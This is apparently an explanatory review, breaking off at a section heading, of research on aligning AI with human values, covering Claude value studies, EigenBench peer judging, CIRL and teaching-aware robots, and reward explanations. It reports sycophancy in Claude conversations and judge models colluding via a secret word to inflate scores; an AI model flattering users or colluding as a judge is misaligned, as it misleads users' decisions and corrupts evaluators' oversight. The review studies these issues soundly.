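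Anthropic argues that the results match how its staff and users describe the models. This is somewhat reassuring, but The Decoder points out that the match is not an independent check, because some of the descriptions are Anthropic's own. What the company wrote when it released the models may also have shaped how staff and users describe them.

A model from the same family may nevertheless be a good observer. Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude may recognise the principles behind Claude's responses better than another model would. Evidence also suggests that models acting as judges can detect faults that they commit when talking to users. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models evaluated posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Models that judged the poster to be in the wrong often left that verdict out when they responded to the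 poster directly. A Claude model could therefore detect flattery in another Claude model's response. It would still miss any flattery that neither model recognises, so the most useful check would be labels from other companies' models and from native speakers.

### EigenBench: models that judge one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses models from several companies to judge one another. A written list of criteria, called a constitution, defines the value being tested. The one for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, such as whether a response seems to come from real care rather than a show of concern. Two models answer the same question, usually one from Reddit, without knowing the criteria. A third model compares the answers without knowing which models wrote them. It sees them in both orders, and if its preference reverses, the result counts as a tie.

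Chang and colleagues use a choice model to turn these comparisons into a table of trust. The entry T(i,j) is the share of its trust that judge i places in model j, and each judge's shares add up to 1. The final score t of model j is

t(j) = sum over all judges i of t(i) × T(i,j)

A judge's judgments therefore count for more if the judge has a high score, much as links from high-scoring cards counted for more in the moral graph. Suppose there are only two models, A and B. As a judge, A gives 0.8 of its trust to itself and 0.2 to B, while B gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to itself. A plain average would give A a score of 0.6. The formula gives A 2/3 and B 1/3, because A's judgments count twice as much as B's: 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3.

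This weighting assumes that models that better embody a value also judge it better. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but may not be of plain speaking. In the example, A also benefits from rating itself highly, although judges in the real procedure aren't told which answers are their own.

The main comparison covered eight models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on kindness and Llama 4 Maverick ranked last. The models' self-ratings were a poor guide to this ranking. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating for kindness but ranked third, while Grok 4 gave itself the maximum rating and ranked sixth. As with the questionnaires, a model's account of its values can differ from how others see its answers.

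To compare the method with human judgement, seven people, including some of the researchers, judged about 50 scenarios each. Chang and colleagues measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in how much they trusted each of the eight models. The average distance was 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. They conclude that models' judgements match people's about as closely as people's match each other's.

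The average for people is too low, however, because it includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those zeros it is about 0.37, so models were closer to people than people were to each other. This could be because the models' opinions were middling, since a judge with middling opinions will be closer to most people than they are to each other. The average answer outperformed the digital twins for much the same reason. A useful baseline would be a judge who trusts all eight models equally. The final kindness scores are only about 0.19 from equal trust, so a distance of 0.31 is not obviously small.

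Another check used graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models judged each other's answers without access to the correct ones, and the resulting ranking closely matched the ranking by test scores (Kendall's tau of 0.77). This result may not carry over to judgments of kindness, because knowledgeable models tend to agree on a science question when they have found the right answer, whereas they might agree on kindness because their developers trained them in similar ways.

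Models acting as judges can also favour answers from models like themselves. When Chang and colleagues told some models to use a secret word and to prefer answers that contained it, those models' scores rose rapidly as the number of such models grew. Models that write in a similar style could raise one another's scores in the same way without anyone intending it.

EigenBench can compare models on the same questions before release, which Anthropic's method cannot do. But its standard is a written list, not the values of the person who asked, and a response can score highly for kindness without giving that person what they needed.

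### Alignment or flattery?

Huang and colleagues call it value mirroring when the user and Claude express the same value, as they might with "independence" in the stroke patient's case. In a separate sample, they found mirroring in 20.1% of supportive interactions, 15.3% of those with reframing and 1.2% of those with strong resistance. When users expressed professionalism, Claude did too 69.1% of the time, compared with 22.9% of the time overall. Some matches will still be coincidences, because certain values are common across Claude's responses.

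The labelling instructions probably contribute to this. They told the model to look for places where Claude endorses the user's values and helps achieve them, so a response that simply does what the user asked can count as expressing the user's values. Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

If the stroke patient has considered the risks and wants to manage alone, Claude's letter helped him act on his values. If he cares more about staying close to his sister but was embarrassed to say so, Claude mistook one proud sentence for a full account of what he values. The same labels fit both cases, so they can't show which is true.

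A model's position between warmth and rigour also cannot show whether it flatters people. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, warn that tests for sycophancy may penalise signs of openness to another person's view, which help people who disagree to talk to each other. When responses had equivalent content, participants in their experiment preferred the more receptive ones and were more willing to seek advice from whoever wrote them. But developers may find it hard to change tone alone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by about 11 points when users stated a belief of their own.

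Direct measurements of sycophancy show that the concern is realistic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of about 38,000 conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. When users pushed back, the rate rose from 9% to 18%. Here too, a Claude model judged whether the behaviour was sycophantic, and the transcripts do not record what people did next.

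Users' immediate approval is an unreliable guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for each type of distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Yet some users later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me", after sending messages that Claude had drafted.

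### What users would have to tell researchers

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) identifies siding with both parties to a conflict as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgements. Researchers could test Claude for this without any information from users by giving it the sister's account in a separate conversation. If Claude told her she was right to insist on a carer and told her brother he was right to refuse one, it would be agreeing with whoever was asking. A consistent answer could still be wrong for the brother.

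To find out whether a response served him, researchers would need a record of his values from before the conversation, collected with his consent by questionnaire or interview. They would also need to contact him weeks later to ask what he did, how it turned out and whether he still stood by the decision. According to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), few studies have connected what an AI agent does turn by turn with how its users fare.

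Anthropic proposes interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, and correlating their answers with the values Claude expressed. This would leave some doubt about whether those values affected the outcomes, because people who receive supportive responses may have already been making better decisions. Randomly assigning volunteers to one of two versions of Claude would remove that doubt. One version could work within the values users state, and the other could first ask about competing values. The second version might ask the stroke patient how he would feel if his sister stopped offering help.

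The mirroring would have been flattery if people in the first group were happier with the conversation on the day but regretted their decisions more often later. If they stood by their decisions at least as often, and those decisions fitted the values they had recorded beforehand, it would have been alignment. Recording values beforehand matters because a persuasive conversation could change what someone values, and their later approval would then partly reflect Claude's influence.

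## The scout game: robots that infer a person's values and explain their own

The studies of Claude's conversations had no independent record of what users valued. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by telling people which values to act on. In the experiment, 135 students directed three simulated robots, which had to infer those values from the plans each student accepted or rejected. The students also estimated what the robots had inferred. The robots inferred the values more accurately when they briefly explained their plans. Longer explanations helped the students understand the robots but gave the robots no clear further benefit.

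The experiment builds on a theory in which a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows. According to the theory, the human should teach the robot through her actions, and the robot should expect her to. Evidence from real people supports the claim about the human better than the claim about the robot.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches an expert at work and infers her reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems. A robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself, when it should make coffee for her. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do when the pot has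 stood on the hotplate too long.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore define cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a game with two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. It has the following parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
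- Θ is the set of preferences the human might have. She knows which one is hers, θ, and the robot does not.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both players receive for a pair of actions in state s.
- P₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states and preferences, which both players know.
- γ is a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in light of everything that has happened so far. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected value of

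R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ...

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the second, and so on. Nothing in the rules tells the human to teach or the robot to learn. Both do so because a robot that knows her preferences will earn more for both of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. But the solution is the best pair of policies that the players could agree on in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such coordination "clearly infeasible in reality".

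### Why a teacher does better than an expert

In their main example, a human makes two office supplies, which can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 - θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them about equally.

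| The human makes | Reward for her turn | The robot then makes | Reward for its turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), but an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. Teaching therefore changes her action for about 11% of possible preferences. For the rest, the expert's choice already leads the robot to the right decision.

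Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid in which some areas are worth more than others. An expert drives straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. A teacher also visits the second-best area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that had watched the teacher lost less reward when they later acted alone than robots that had watched the expert.

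The robot's performance also depended on how rational it assumed the person to be. A robot that assumed she acted randomly learned nothing from her route, while one that assumed she acted perfectly could not distinguish between the many reward functions for which the same route is best. The robot did best when it assumed she would choose well but make some mistakes.

### Cooking with a robot that expects a lesson

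People do not solve such games exactly, so *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) bases the human player on psychological models of how people choose and teach. In its ChefWorld game, a human wants soup but cannot tell the robot, which initially believes that she wants salad. Both dishes need toast, but soup needs puréed tomatoes, while salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast.

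At one point the human waits instead of adding an ingredient. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to infer that she wants soup. A teaching-aware robot assumes she chooses her actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so the robot concludes that she wants soup.

The calculation uses the choice model and then updates the robot's belief:

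P(a | θ) ∝ exp(βQ(a; θ))

new belief in θ ∝ P(a | θ) × old belief in θ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Q(a; θ) is the best result the team can expect if the human takes action a, including the benefit of what the robot learns from it. The constant β plays the role of k, so a high β means she rarely makes mistakes. The two lines depend on each other because what she should do depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on what she would do. Fisac and colleagues find a consistent solution by working backwards from the last turn of the game.

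They then simulated games with four recipes and compared two teams. In one, the human acted without considering what the robot didn't know, and the robot read her actions literally. In the other, she used her actions to teach the robot, and the robot expected her to. The table shows how often each team cooked the right dish.

| Simulated human | No teaching, literal robot | Teaching, teaching-aware robot |
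|---|---|---|
| Very error-prone (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Error-prone (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The second team did about as well with a teacher who often erred (β = 2.5) as the first did with a perfectly rational human. These are best-case figures because the simulated human behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed. The human and the robot may also settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a blue and a red button. Pressing blue could mean "fetch the blue object" or, if both players expect it, "fetch the red one", and the mathematics favours neither reading.

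The two teams also differ in both the human's behaviour and the robot's, so the table cannot show which difference matters more. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, paired each kind of human with each kind of robot in a similar cooking game with four recipes. In the results below, both robots assumed the human was perfectly rational.

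| Simulated human | Literal robot | Teaching-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, never errs | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, sometimes errs | 97% | 96% |
| Does not teach, never errs | 70% | 74% |
| Does not teach, sometimes errs | 38% | 36% |

Almost all the benefit came from the human's teaching. When she taught, a literal robot did as well as a teaching-aware one, which expected a lesson. The teaching-aware robot had a clear advantage only when both robots expected the human to make mistakes. Then the literal robot's success rate with a teacher fell to 75%, while the teaching-aware robot's stayed above 96%.

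Malik and colleagues' main contribution was a faster method. Earlier methods had to consider every possible plan linking each recipe to a human action. Because the human knows her own goal, a program can work out her best response to each of the robot's plans and ignore the rest. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

They also ran a pilot with 12 people, most of them with a technical background. Each person cooked with each robot four times, once each with two, three, four and five recipes. The teaching-aware robot had a significant advantage only with five recipes, which each person tried just once with each robot. Ten of the 12 preferred it, but Malik and colleagues had described it to them as a "student" and the other as an "observer", and people may simply like working with a keen student. Many participants said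 they had behaved much the same with both robots. One picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, as a teacher would.

### When expecting a teacher backfires

A robot can also read too much into what someone does. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass and sees a woman take the pavement. If grass is allowed, she is equally likely to take either route when she isn't teaching the robot, but will always cross the grass when she is, to make clear that it's allowed.

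Suppose a robot starts out thinking that walking on the grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, and then sees a woman take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, because she would take the pavement half the time if grass were allowed and every time if it were not. A teaching-aware robot lowers it to zero. If she was only walking to work, the teaching-aware robot is now certain that grass is forbidden, even though she never meant to tell it that.

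Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one in any game where both players have the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are:

1. a teaching-aware robot with a human who teaches
2. a literal robot with a human who teaches
3. a literal robot with a human who doesn't teach
4. a teaching-aware robot with a human who doesn't teach

The proof compares each pair with the next. The first pair does at least as well as the second because a teaching-aware robot is defined as the best partner for a human who teaches. The second does at least as well as the third because teaching a literal robot is assumed to do no worse than acting normally. The third does at least as well as the fourth because a literal robot is the best partner for someone who isn't teaching.

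The choice of robot depends on how many people teach, as well as on the ranking. If nearly everyone did, the teaching-aware robot could still do better on average. Milli and Dragan therefore turned to an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and they earned that person's points too.

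Even from people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the dangerous colours slightly more accurately than the teaching-aware one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching-aware robot used a leading model of teaching from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these people's routes. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the teaching-aware robot more. But letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching did not help. They also found that a model can get better at predicting what people do while the robot using it gets worse at inferring what they want.

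This is a warning for anyone who validates a value model only by predicting held-out choices. It also suggests that developers could use the second direction of alignment differently, by building robots simple enough for people to teach instead of robots that look for hidden lessons.

### Three scouts and a commander

Yuan and colleagues combined the two approaches, using robots that expected to be taught and also told the teacher what they were trying to do. In their game, the participant commands three robot scouts that must find a safe path across a 20-by-20 grid but can see only what is near them. The scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources such as gold. At the start, the participant receives a weight for each goal. The weights add up to 1 and are hidden from the scouts.

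Yuan and colleagues prepared seven sets of weights. Four had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except resources. The scouts always began by assuming each goal had a weight of 0.25.

In every round, each scout proposes a path, and the participant accepts or rejects it. Three proposals give eight possible combinations of answers. The scouts use the participant's answers to revise their estimate of the weights before they move. If the participant rejects a proposal, the scout uses the revised estimate to choose a new path without asking again. If it asked again, the participant could steer the scouts by rejecting everything until she saw the path she wanted.

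The scouts score a plan by multiplying its expected progress on each goal by the goal's estimated weight and adding the results. They always propose the highest-scoring candidate they have generated. Yuan and colleagues decided against having the scouts propose the plans they were least sure about. The scouts could learn more that way, but such proposals would make them look unreliable and hide what they were trying to achieve. If three proposals in a row ignore suspicious devices, a participant whose main goal is to investigate those devices can tell that the scouts have misunderstood her.

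### Reading an answer literally

A literal reading treats each answer as a judgement of the plan. Yuan and colleagues calculate the probability that a participant will accept a proposal with the choice model:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(-β₁ θ·(f₁ - f₀)))

f₁ lists the expected progress on each goal if the scouts include the proposed path in their plan, and f₀ lists it if they leave the path out. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight in θ and adding the results. The constant β₁ again plays the role of k.

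A simplified version of the game has only two goals, time and gold. The participant's weights are either (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7), and the scouts consider both equally likely. One scout proposes a shortcut that gains 2 units of time and loses 1 unit of gold. The calculation below uses β₁ = 1.

| Weights on time and gold | Worth of the shortcut | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 × 2 - 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 | 0.75 |
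| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 × 2 - 0.7 × 1 = -0.1 | 0.475 |

If the participant accepts the shortcut, the probability of the first set of weights rises from 0.5 to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.475), or 0.61. If she rejects it, the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.525), or 0.32. One answer is weak evidence of her values, because a participant who mainly wants gold would still accept the shortcut almost half the time, as it leaves her only 0.1 worse off on balance.

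The real scouts keep one estimate of the weights instead of choosing between two sets. After each answer, they adjust it in the direction that would have made that answer more probable. Suppose the estimate is (0.5, 0.5), which makes acceptance 62% likely, and the learning rate, which scales each adjustment, is 0.1. An acceptance moves the estimate to about (0.56, 0.44). A rejection moves it further, to about (0.4, 0.6), because rejection was less likely.

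### Reading an answer as a lesson

A robot that assumes the participant is trying to teach it also considers the answers the participant could have given but did not. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation, where someone who says she likes warm coffee probably doesn't like it hot, or she would have said so.

In the example, a participant who mainly wants gold is nearly indifferent to the shortcut. But if she knows that accepting it will make the scouts value time more, she has a reason to reject it. Suppose that, as a teacher, she would accept it with a probability of only 0.2, while a participant who mainly wants to save time would accept it with a probability of 0.9. An acceptance would then raise the probability of the time-saving weights to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82, compared with 0.61 under the literal reading. If the participant was only judging the shortcut, 0.61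 was the right figure, and the scouts are now too confident.

The scouts' algorithm is based on *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), which argues that a helpful teacher is not enough for the most effective learning, because the learner must also exploit the fact that the teacher is helping. For each of the eight combinations of answers m, the scouts work out the estimate θ_m that a literal reading would produce. They assume that the participant favours the combination that brings this estimate closest to her true weights θ*:

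q(m) ∝ exp(-β₂‖θ_m - θ*‖²)

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, and β₂ determines how strongly she favours the most instructive answers. After an answer arrives, the scouts first make the literal adjustment and then add a second one:

θ_new = θ_m + 2β₂η²(g(m) - average g)

Here η is the learning rate, g(m) is the direction of the literal adjustment for the answers received, and the average covers all eight combinations, weighted by q. The extra term pushes the estimate further in the direction that distinguishes her actual answers from the others she might have given. The formula for q depends on the true weights, which the scouts do not know, so they use θ_m instead.

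Yuan and colleagues stop at this level of reasoning. They could also have modelled a participant who knows that the scouts expect lessons, and scouts that know she knows this, but people seldom reason that far.

All three groups in the experiment played with scouts that used the same teaching-aware algorithm, so the results cannot show whether it learned faster than a literal one would have. Given Milli and Dragan's findings, this comparison would have been worth making. The assumption that the human is teaching is at least more reasonable for the scouts than for a robot watching someone walk to work, because the scouts' commander knows that they are learning from her answers.

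### How the scouts explained their plans

The groups differed only in the explanations they received. The first saw each proposed path on the map with a plain description of it. The second also saw one sentence about the path's main benefit, for example that it ranked in the top 1% of candidate paths for saving time. The third saw that sentence and a fuller explanation, for example that a scout was prioritizing saving time over exploring the map and collecting resources. The fuller explanation also described how the scouts' estimates of the weights were changing.

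A program built the explanations from templates. The scouts' planner supplied the content, such as the current estimate of the weights, and a separate model chose the form, such as whether to compare the path with an alternative. After each round, participants rated how satisfied they were with the latest proposals and explanations. The program used these ratings to track which kinds of explanation each person found helpful, and it shortened messages when it repeated them.

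An explanation can please someone without giving her an accurate picture of the robot. Yuan and colleagues could check for this in their evaluation because they also asked participants to estimate the scouts' weights.

### What people and scouts learned about each other

Each group had 45 people, mostly psychology students, who played about 16 rounds on average. Yuan and colleagues measured how accurately the scouts had inferred the players' values. They ranked the four goals by their true weights and by the scouts' estimated weights, then calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

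| Group | Tau between true and inferred values | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | about 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | about 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | about 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts improved in every group, but they did significantly better with either kind of explanation than with none. This difference had appeared by a quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds. Scouts did not do significantly better or worse with full explanations than with brief ones, although full explanations made the game almost ten minutes longer.

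A robot learns more when it explains its plans because the explanations change what a person's answer means. Someone who sees only a blue line on a map may reject it because it looks long or strays near a bomb. One sentence explaining that the path saves time is enough to let her accept or reject it for the reason that matters to the scouts. The scouts may then be learning less from her judgement of the plans than from her reaction to the name of a goal, which works here because the scouts and the participant share the same list of four goals.

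Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the extra detail did not help the scouts. Participants may have had no attention left for it while reading three messages and studying a map, or the eight possible answers may have been too few for better-informed participants to express what they knew.

A tau of 0.5 would normally mean that three-quarters of the pairs of goals are in the right order. But if one goal is dominant and the other three have equal weights, only three of the six pairs have a right order. Scouts that put the dominant goal first but ranked the others arbitrarily would then score 0.5 or about 0.7, depending on how the formula treats ties, so the scores may understate how well the scouts understood their missions. Part of the shortfall may also come from students who misjudged a proposal or forgot their weights. Testing the scouts with a simulated commander who always answers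 according to the model would help show how much.

To measure how well participants understood the scouts' values, Yuan and colleagues regularly asked them to set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. The scouts never saw these settings. Participants who received only proposals were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the beginning. Those who received brief explanations improved and finished ahead of the proposals-only group. Those who received full explanations did best, and were significantly ahead of both other groups from the middle of the game onwards.

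Participants therefore could not learn what the scouts were trying to achieve just by watching their proposals. The advantage of full explanations over brief ones is less surprising, because full explanations covered changes in the scouts' estimates and so gave participants part of the answer.

Yuan and colleagues excluded some students in a way that may have made the groups look more different than they were. Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, the researchers excluded 19 for failing attention checks during the game and 13 more because their alignment results were unusually high or low. Those 13 included seven from the full-explanation group and two from the brief-explanation group. Removing people for unusual results reduces the variation within groups, which makes differences between groups appear more reliable. The largest differences would probably remain if those 13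 students were included, but the smaller ones, such as the advantage of full over brief explanations at the end (p = 0.031), might not.

Explanations did not significantly affect trust. Every five rounds, participants said how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts' actions were to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination and could make no catastrophic mistakes, so participants had little reason to distrust them. Other experiments have tested trust, and explanations of reward functions, in settings where misplaced trust has harmful consequences.

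### Values on loan

Because the researchers assigned the weights, they had an exact record of the values the machine was supposed to infer, which no other case so far has had. But assigning the weights also removed much of what makes the problem hard. The London traveller could not say that she gives 30% of her concern to the striking train drivers, and she has to work out what she thinks as the options appear. The students had their percentages on the screen throughout and could have sent them in one message if the rules had allowed it.

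The game also used only seven sets of weights, all on the same four goals, which the scouts knew from the start, so they never had to discover a goal missing from their list. If a participant had cared about keeping the scouts out of danger, the scouts would have had to interpret her rejections as a wish for more gold or less speed. The values a person brings to a real task are often missing from such a list, because she mentions them only when a plan conflicts with them.

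The weights stayed fixed for the whole game, so the experiment did not test whether the scouts would notice a change of mission. A conversation with a chatbot can change what a person values, but the scouts' explanations could not, because students had to follow their assigned weights even if they found the scouts' reasons for saving time convincing.

Yuan and colleagues list how alignment affects performance as a question for future work. A higher tau does not necessarily mean a better path. If two goals usually lead to the same squares, the scouts can rank them in the wrong order and still choose the right route. When two goals compete, a small error in the weights can matter a great deal.

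### When the human has to guess what the robot believes

To teach a robot well, a person needs to know what it has already understood. Fisac and colleagues assumed that she could compute the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* is a paper by Li, Shi and colleagues from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It drops the assumption that she knows the robot's belief exactly, and instead gives the simulated human her own estimate, which can be wrong and which she updates as she and the robot work together.

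The human estimates the robot's belief with a particle filter, which tracks something hidden using many guesses. The program starts with 100 guesses at the robot's belief. After each turn, it updates every guess as the robot would have updated its own belief. It then gives more weight to the guesses that best predicted the robot's next move and draws a new set of 100 in proportion to the weights. If the robot reaches for the tomatoes, more of the new guesses will be ones in which it expects soup. The human then chooses the action that would best correct or confirm what she thinks the robot believes.

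Li and colleagues compared this method with three others in a version of ChefWorld and in a game about collecting rewards on a grid. In ChefWorld, the method gave the robot the most confidence in the human's true preference, and it earned the highest reward in the versions with eight and ten recipes. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of guessing the robot's belief, because the simulated human's behaviour depended partly on the algorithm under test. Some methods were therefore tested with a human who taught better, as well as with a different robot.

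A further experiment varied how rational the human was. With β at 0.5, she acted so erratically that neither side settled on a stable view of the other. With higher β, her estimate of the robot's belief eventually matched that belief.

| Rationality of the simulated human | Steps until her estimate settled |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | about 260 |
| β = 5 | about 140 |
| β = 10 | about 80 |

However, the robot learned her preferences better at β = 5 than at β = 10. Li and colleagues infer that a nearly perfect human takes fewer actions that serve mainly to inform the robot. They conclude that a shared understanding of the robot's belief is necessary for value alignment but does not guarantee it. A commander may know that her scouts think time is her most important goal, and they may still be wrong. To correct them, she has to keep giving answers that distinguish her true weights from every alternative.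 She could not do this in the scout game if gold always lay along the quickest path.

The change is also more one-sided than it appears. When Li and colleagues' robot interprets the human's actions, it uses its own belief instead of her estimate of that belief, on the assumption that the two will eventually match. Early in the game, when they differ most, the robot therefore still assumes that she knows what it believes. If she repeats a lesson it has already learned, it cannot tell that she has misjudged what it knows.

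All the humans in these tests were simulated, and real people may not be able to do what the particle filter does. Li and colleagues' robots give no explanations, so the human has to infer the robots' beliefs from their actions alone. The students who saw only the scouts' proposals were in much the same position, and after about 15 rounds their estimates of the scouts' weights were no better than at the start.

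## Whether people can learn what a machine values, and how they change in the process

In the scout game, students learned the robots' priorities from explanations, not from watching the robots. Experiments on explaining reward functions also support telling people directly. A plain list of what a machine values works well even when it is long, although people find it tiring to use. Researchers know much less about how people change as they work with such machines. A robot that adopts its human partner's values can gain that person's trust without clearly improving the team's results. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that could show whether people who come to agree with a machine have learned something or yielded to its influence.

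### Six kinds of explanation

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposed that a robot should tell a human teacher its estimate of her goals, because she may struggle to keep track of it. Sanneman and Shah planned an experiment to find out how the robot should do this for linear reward functions, which, like the scouts', are weighted sums of features.

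Suppose a robot that carries supplies around a hospital weights keeping clear of patients at 0.5, speed at 0.3 and quiet at 0.2. Sanneman and Shah distinguish explanations that describe such features from those that show the resulting behaviour.

| Explanation | Describes | What a nurse would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward function | Features | All three features with their weights |
| Feature subset | Features | Only patients and speed, with their weights |
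| Abstraction | Features | Broader concepts, such as consideration for patients (0.7) and speed (0.3) |
| Demonstrations | Behaviour | The robot's best route and its worst |
| Policy summary | Behaviour | Clips of moments when a wrong move would cost the most |
| Reward decomposition | Behaviour | What each move at such a moment would gain on each feature |

A list of the robot's value weights is complete, but a nurse may be unable to keep twenty weights in mind or work out how the robot will act on them. Demonstrations of the robot's behaviour spare her that work but leave her unsure what the weights are.

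### Measuring what someone has understood

Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests. In two of them, a person names the features she thinks the robot uses and says which matter more, either in her own words or by choosing from a list that includes false features. Her score is the number of correct items in her answer, divided by the number of distinct items in her answer and the correct answer combined. The hospital robot has three features and three comparisons between them, so the correct answer has six items. A nurse who names patients and speed, and says that patients matter more, gets three of the six and scores 0.5. If she also names battery life, which the robot ignores, she scores 3/7, or 0.43.

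The other two tests concern behaviour. In one, she picks the route that the robot would consider best from several, and her score is the share of correct picks. In the other, she plans the best route herself:

score = 1 - (reward of the best route - reward of her route) / reward of the best route

If the best route earns 10 points and hers earns 8, she scores 0.8. The formula works only when the best route earns a positive reward. If the best route lost 10 points and hers lost 20, she would score 2, above the perfect score of 1, even though her route was worse.

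Using both kinds of test matters because a nurse might recite the weights correctly and still step into the robot's path. The tests about features also favour direct explanations, which have just given people the answers. In the scout game, students only estimated weights, so their scores may be a poor measure of how well they could have predicted the scouts' next move.

### What worked with complex functions

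*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared ways of explaining reward functions with different numbers of features. More features meant a heavier workload and poorer understanding, but direct information about the reward function was effective at every level of complexity. Sanneman and Shah had expected descriptions of features to work better in simple settings and displays of behaviour to work better in complex ones, but showing behaviour did not have the expected advantage in complex settings.

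Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except direct information. When the functions were complex, participants also had a lower workload with abstractions and rated them more highly, but had a higher workload with complete or nearly complete information. A designer could therefore show the broad concepts first and keep the full list available for anyone who needs to check a detail.

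These results apply to functions that people can read. Sanneman and Shah acknowledge that a direct explanation may be impossible when a neural network has learned features that mean nothing to a person. An earlier experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations of an agent that played a simple strategy game. Its 124 participants saw a map of what the agent was attending to, bars showing the types of reward it expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

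Understanding a robot is useful for alignment only if people can do something with what they learn. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman expects this understanding to help people teach the robot more efficiently. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests a version of this idea on a real robot arm. Before a participant demonstrates the right movement, the arm either acts on what it has learned so far or says which feature it is unsure about, such as a nearby person or laptop. The hypothesis is that the verbal explanation leads to demonstrations that teach the robot a better reward function. Measuring how good that reward function is comes closer to what alignment needs than scoring how well people recall weights.

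### When a robot adopts its partner's values

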